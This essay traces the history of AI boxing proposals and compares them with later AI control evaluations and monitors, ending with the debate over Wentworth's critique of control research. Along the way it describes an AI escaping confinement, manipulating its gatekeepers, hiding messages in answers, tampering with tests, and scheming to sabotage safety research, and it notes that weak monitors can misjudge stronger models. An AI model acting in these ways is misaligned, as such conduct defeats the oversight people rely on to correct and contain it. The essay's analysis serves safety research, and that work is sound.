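Philosophers and others took up the paper quickly. Chalmers, in *The Singularity*, replied to a symposium of 26 contributions, though only some of them engaged with the article in detail. Yampolskiy (2011), in *Leakproofing the singularity*, set out to define the confinement problem formally and proposed a protocol for a more secure box. People would ask the AI only "safe" questions, which they could have answered without its help. For example, a scientist might have two possible cures for cancer, each needing three years to test, and no idea which is more likely to succeed. The AI could say which to try first. Its answer would fit in a single bit, leaving little room for a hidden message,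 and a bad answer would delay the scientist by three years but wouldn't prevent them from finding the cure.

Yampolskiy hoped that such a protocol might delay the harm from superintelligence while people benefited from its answers. A forum critic doubted that anyone could find questions that were both this safe and worth asking, and expected a determined superintelligence to get people to relax the rules gradually. The doubt about usefulness seems fair, since an AI that gives one-bit answers to questions people could settle themselves has some use, but much less than one that can do the research.

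Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute examined a less restricted design in *Thinking inside the box* (2012), an "oracle" that would act on the world only by answering questions. They found considerable problems even with this, and analysed several methods of controlling it. Armstrong's *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI* concluded that oracles weren't particularly safe, because people could still fall into traps, be manipulated or come to depend on the answers. But he considered them strictly safer than AI that acts freely, and thought developers could add many further precautions.

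Armstrong had also suggested monitoring a superintelligence through a chain of progressively weaker AI systems, ending with one that people could understand. Yampolskiy's 2012 survey reports that Armstrong recognised that meaning might get lost along the chain and that a weaker system might misjudge a stronger one. Redwood's trusted monitors are a shorter version of the same idea, and they too might misjudge a stronger model. By 2023, however, researchers could test the arrangement with two real models and count the mistakes.

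Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) brought these debates to many more readers. It treats boxing as one of several ways to limit what an AI can do, alongside weakening the system and installing tripwires, which shut it down at signs of dangerous behaviour. Bostrom considered all of these methods temporary and secondary. They might help during development, but someone would eventually have to give the AI acceptable aims.

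Later work was closer to engineering. *The AGI Containment Problem* (2016), by James Babcock, János Kramár and Yampolskiy, dealt with how to test an AI of human-level intelligence or above. They expected careful teams to test such a system extensively before using it, but warned that the tests might be dangerous, because the AI could tamper with them, copy itself onto the internet or talk its operators into doing something harmful. Babcock, Kramár and Yampolskiy (2017) then published guidelines for software containers that researchers could use to study an AI while guarding against leaks, manipulation and cyberattacks from inside.

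### Was boxing dismissed?

AI boxing was largely dismissed in informal discussion. According to Yudkowsky, the standard reply was that a superintelligence would talk its way out. In a 2012 survey, Yampolskiy reported a general consensus that nobody could keep such a system confined, and named Yudkowsky as the researcher who had done most to discredit boxing.

But that consensus was about permanently confining a superintelligence, and the same writers viewed boxing more favorably as a temporary measure. Chalmers recommended it for early systems, Armstrong wanted to add layers of precautions to it, and Bostrom gave it a supporting role. Yampolskiy thought secure long-term confinement unlikely but hoped to give researchers "a little more time" to find a lasting solution. Even the gatekeeper who lost Yudkowsky's third game still supported some form of boxing. He wrote that it seemed cheap and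 potentially helpful, and that nearly everyone he had discussed it with at the Singularity Institute and the Future of Humanity Institute agreed.

Some authors rejected the general approach. Yampolskiy and Fox (2014), in *Safety Engineering for Artificial General Intelligence*, called it misguided to try to limit AI's harmful effects by constraining its behaviour, and argued for building systems around what humans value. Yampolskiy (2022), in *On the Controllability of Artificial Intelligence*, argued that people could never fully control advanced AI. This is in tension with his own protocol, although someone can consistently expect a safeguard to fail eventually and still want to use it.

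Boxing therefore had a poor reputation but moderate support. People could easily endorse it as a supplement to a future solution, but they could also put it off, because the machine it was meant to contain didn't exist and nobody needed to build a box soon.

### The two receptions side by side

| | AI boxing | Control evaluations |
|---|---|---|
| System assumed | Usually a superintelligence, sometimes an early human-level AI | Current agents and their successors, up to roughly the ability of human experts |
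| How people could test a claim | Role-play between two people; otherwise argument and analogy | A red team attacks safeguards around real models |
| Who had a use for the answer | Mainly people deciding which safety research to pursue | Researchers, and also developers running agents and governments assessing them |
| Where authors published | Personal web pages, forums, philosophy journals and academic books | Machine learning papers, forums, company policies and government reports |
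| What institutions did | Research institutes analysed the idea | The UK institute set up a research team and a red team; developers built monitors and described attacks on them in policies or reports |

Boxing and control researchers also wanted different things from the AI. Boxing makes an AI safe mostly by limiting what gets out, so the safest box is also the least useful. Control researchers start with a model that a company wants to use, with the access its job requires.

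This difference helps with a problem that much of the boxing literature did not address. A forum contributor complained that Chalmers, Yampolskiy, Armstrong and their co-authors had discussed only whether containment could work, which left the impression that a secure box would be enough. But a developer with a secure box might open it to get more work out of the AI, and a competitor might never have built one. Control evaluations don't remove this competitive pressure either, but they are easier to reconcile with it because the company can use its model.

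The literatures on control and boxing overlapped more in where they were published than the table might suggest. Control researchers also argued their case on LessWrong, the forum Yudkowsky founded, and the best-known criticism of their work appeared there. Boxing, however, never became part of a developer's rules. The first safety frameworks appeared in 2023, after most of the boxing literature, so in 2012 or 2016 no company had a policy that could have included a requirement for a tested container.

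### Why did control get further?

The obvious explanation for the difference in reception is that control targets weaker systems. Safeguards are much easier to believe in against an agent that makes mistakes than against a mind that thinks a million times faster than its guards. Control researchers chose their target with this in mind. In a passage that one of them quoted in the replies to *The Case Against AI Control Research*, they wrote that safety with "wildly superintelligent" AI would be impossible without alignment or something similar. They said control depends on a small enough capability gap between the strongest model and the people and weaker models overseeing it.

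But Chalmers had already said in 2010 that confinement had better prospects with early systems, and Babcock, Kramár and Yampolskiy wrote about testing AI at human level and above. Neither argument led to anything like the later adoption of control evaluations. Aiming at a weaker system may have been necessary for that adoption, but it can't have been enough on its own.

Control evaluations also produce a number. In the AXRP podcast interview *AI Control with Buck Shlegeris and Ryan Greenblatt* (2024), Shlegeris described safety through control as "a lot more methodologically simple" to think about and ensure than making sure a model won't try to cause harm. A researcher can publish a result, and others can test the same safeguards with a better attack. That probably explains much of the interest from machine learning researchers, who could do little with a game whose transcripts were secret.

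The appeal of measurement explains less about companies' behavior. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all deployed monitors before they had published much evidence that the monitors would withstand an attack. If the companies had mainly wanted the measurement, one would expect them to have run control evaluations first and then deployed monitors that passed.

The arrival of agents inside AI companies fits the companies' behaviour better. They had reason to monitor agents for ordinary mistakes, whether or not they expected any to be hostile. In 2026, a model under test at the UK institute attacked a real software project. The incident probably made the threat easier to take seriously, but it can't explain the institute's control team or the companies' monitors, which already existed.

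However, AI agents can't explain why the idea spread in 2024, when researchers were still writing about hypothetical deployments. Safety cases explain it better, because control evaluations gave developers writing a safety case a ready procedure to use once models were no longer too weak to do harm.

A fit with ordinary security practice seems less important by itself, because boxing had one from the beginning. Boxing grew out of Lampson's question, and the 2017 guidelines treated an AI much as a security engineer would treat dangerous software. Google DeepMind compares agents with employees who might turn against the company. That comparison is more useful to a large firm than the picture of a prisoner in a box, because firms already have staff who deal with insider threats. But it only became practical once AI systems were doing employees' work.

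The remaining factor is the small network of authors, whose joint papers and job changes almost certainly affected how fast the idea of control evaluations spread and which words companies used for it. But the people who wrote about boxing were also a small circle. Chalmers cited Yudkowsky's games, Yampolskiy built on Chalmers, and Bostrom co-wrote the oracle paper before his book. The difference is that no developer at the time had a system to contain.

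The record can't show whether control researchers' access to companies led to adoption or followed from it. A company with thousands of agents in its codebase has good reason to invite people who study how to supervise them. OpenAI, whose links with these researchers are less visible, suggested testing its monitors with a purpose-built hostile agent. This is some evidence that a company could arrive at the method without them, though the idea had been public for more than a year by then.

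It is just as hard to separate the effects of control's focus on weaker systems and its measurable results from the effect of agents arriving. Researchers can only measure safeguards around a system that exists, so Redwood would have had no system to run the same test on in 2012. The systems that existed in 2023 were weak, and companies were about to deploy them as agents.

### A superintelligence would still get out

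Vinge's objection applies to control as much as to boxing, and control researchers mostly accept it. Korbak, for example, accepted it for models at the highest AI control level. Armstrong's worry about weak systems judging strong ones also applies to those models, because a trusted monitor is no use if it can't understand what it is monitoring.

They disagree about how soon the method fails. Shlegeris thinks control techniques probably reduce the risk from models that are "moderately superintelligent", while admitting that the term is vague. Another participant in the same discussion distinguished three levels of AI: AI that is broadly useful but no better than a fairly smart person at taking over the world, AI as clever as the most brilliant humans, and overwhelming superintelligence. This participant saw no reason for control to stop working between the first and second levels, though it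 would get harder and people might have to settle for less useful work.

Boxing's defenders had also hoped to buy time, but control researchers are more specific about how they would use it. One of them described an exit plan for control, in which people use controlled models to develop AI that is trustworthy and capable enough to take over all human work on safety, without being superintelligent. The plan fails if the controlled models' research is bad, and John Wentworth thinks it probably will be.

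### The case against control research

In *The Case Against AI Control Research* (January 2025), John Wentworth argued that control researchers were working on a small part of the danger. He accepted the usual range of 2% to 20% for the chance that an early, roughly human-level AI would successfully scheme against people. But he thought most of the risk came later, from superintelligence, which he believed humanity had no idea how to align.

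The hope behind control is that early AI will help solve the problem of aligning superintelligence. In Wentworth's view, the most likely failure is that it produces "slop", research that looks fine at first but is wrong. The mistake would be hard to find because nobody can safely build a superintelligence just to check an alignment method. The company would believe it had solved the problem, build a superintelligence and lose control of it. This failure doesn't require deliberate deception, so researchers could correctly conclude that the early system wasn't scheming and still follow its bad advice. Asking the AI to criticise its own proposal wouldn't help much, because it is easier to find arguments that sound good to a particular group of researchers than to solve the problem.

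Wentworth also doubted that lessons from control would carry over to stronger systems, and noted that most control researchers didn't expect them to. He thought that adding more generations of AI between the first useful systems and superintelligence made things worse, because each generation would have to help align the next. People would then need good research from the whole chain, not merely an absence of sabotage at the start.

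Yudkowsky had made a similar complaint about boxing. He wrote that people should be very suspicious of anyone who proposed to solve the problem with only ordinary effort, and he counted keeping an AI in a box among the clever shortcuts. Both critics object to containment partly because it seems manageable, so people may work on it instead of the problem that will decide the outcome.

Shlegeris called Wentworth's post a reasonable account of the main limits of control, but found it "very unconvincing" as a reason to give control less than about 20% of all safety research. He thought it was robustly good to stop an early scheming AI from escaping or massively sabotaging research. An escaped AI might, for example, push developers into building superintelligence that they would not otherwise have built. He also thought control research included getting useful research out of a scheming model,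 although most work so far had dealt with preventing catastrophes because that was simpler. He considered getting good research out of a model that isn't scheming, which is closer to Wentworth's concern, a valuable but separate problem.

Shlegeris acknowledged that he hadn't justified his estimate of control's importance in detail. About eight months later, Wentworth wrote that neither of them had argued seriously against the other's central belief. Wentworth expected scheming by early AI to be unlikely or comparatively easy to fix, while Shlegeris expected the opposite.

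One reader used invented numbers to compare spending on control with spending on alignment. The reader assumed a 10% risk of catastrophe from early AI, followed by a 99% risk from superintelligence, which gives humanity a 0.9% chance of getting through both. Spending a billion dollars on control might halve the early risk to 5%, raising that chance to 0.95%. Spending the same sum on alignment instead might cut the later risk to 98%, raising the chance to 1.8%. The reader concluded that both were excellent value and that the model was not an argument against control.

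That is true if money is plentiful. With only one billion dollars to spend, alignment adds eighteen times as much as control, which is close to Wentworth's claim. But this result depends heavily on the later risk being 99%. In this model, a billion dollars roughly doubles the odds of surviving whichever stage it is spent on. If the later risk were 50%, alignment would add only six times as much as control, and at 10% the two would be equal. Someone who finds superintelligence less hopeless than Wentworth does therefore has reason to value control more, even if they accept the rest of the argument.

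Several commenters also feared that companies would use controlled models to speed up the race to superintelligence at least as much as they used them for safety. Shlegeris answered that this objection applies to anything that gives developers more options during that period, though that doesn't make it wrong. Another commenter suggested that scheming models would rather sabotage safety research than research that makes AI more capable, so control would help safety more. Not everyone was convinced, because an early AI might also have reason to fear its successors and want the safety research to succeed.

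A different worry was that control would prevent small disasters that might have frightened people into acting. Someone replied that alignment research could have the same effect, and that control might catch a model misbehaving and so give a warning without the disaster. This reply seems better than the objection, though it assumes that a company that caught its model would tell others. One critic also thought that monitoring huge numbers of unwilling AI systems to make them work could be a moral horror. A control researcher was sympathetic but thought the actual techniques did little except thwart any wish the systems had to take over. The researcher favoured learning what AI systems want and compensating them, for instance by preserving their weights.

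Wentworth's argument is about where safety researchers should spend their time, and it is strong on that question. A year later, one reader still called it the cleanest account of how slop could lead to disaster and often used it when deciding what to work on. It gives a company much less reason to leave its safeguards untested. An engineer responsible for thousands of agents with access to internal code doesn't have to choose between testing the monitor and aligning a superintelligence, and most of the adoption since 2025 has come from organisations in roughly that position. Nobody had that engineer's job when critics were arguing against AI boxing.
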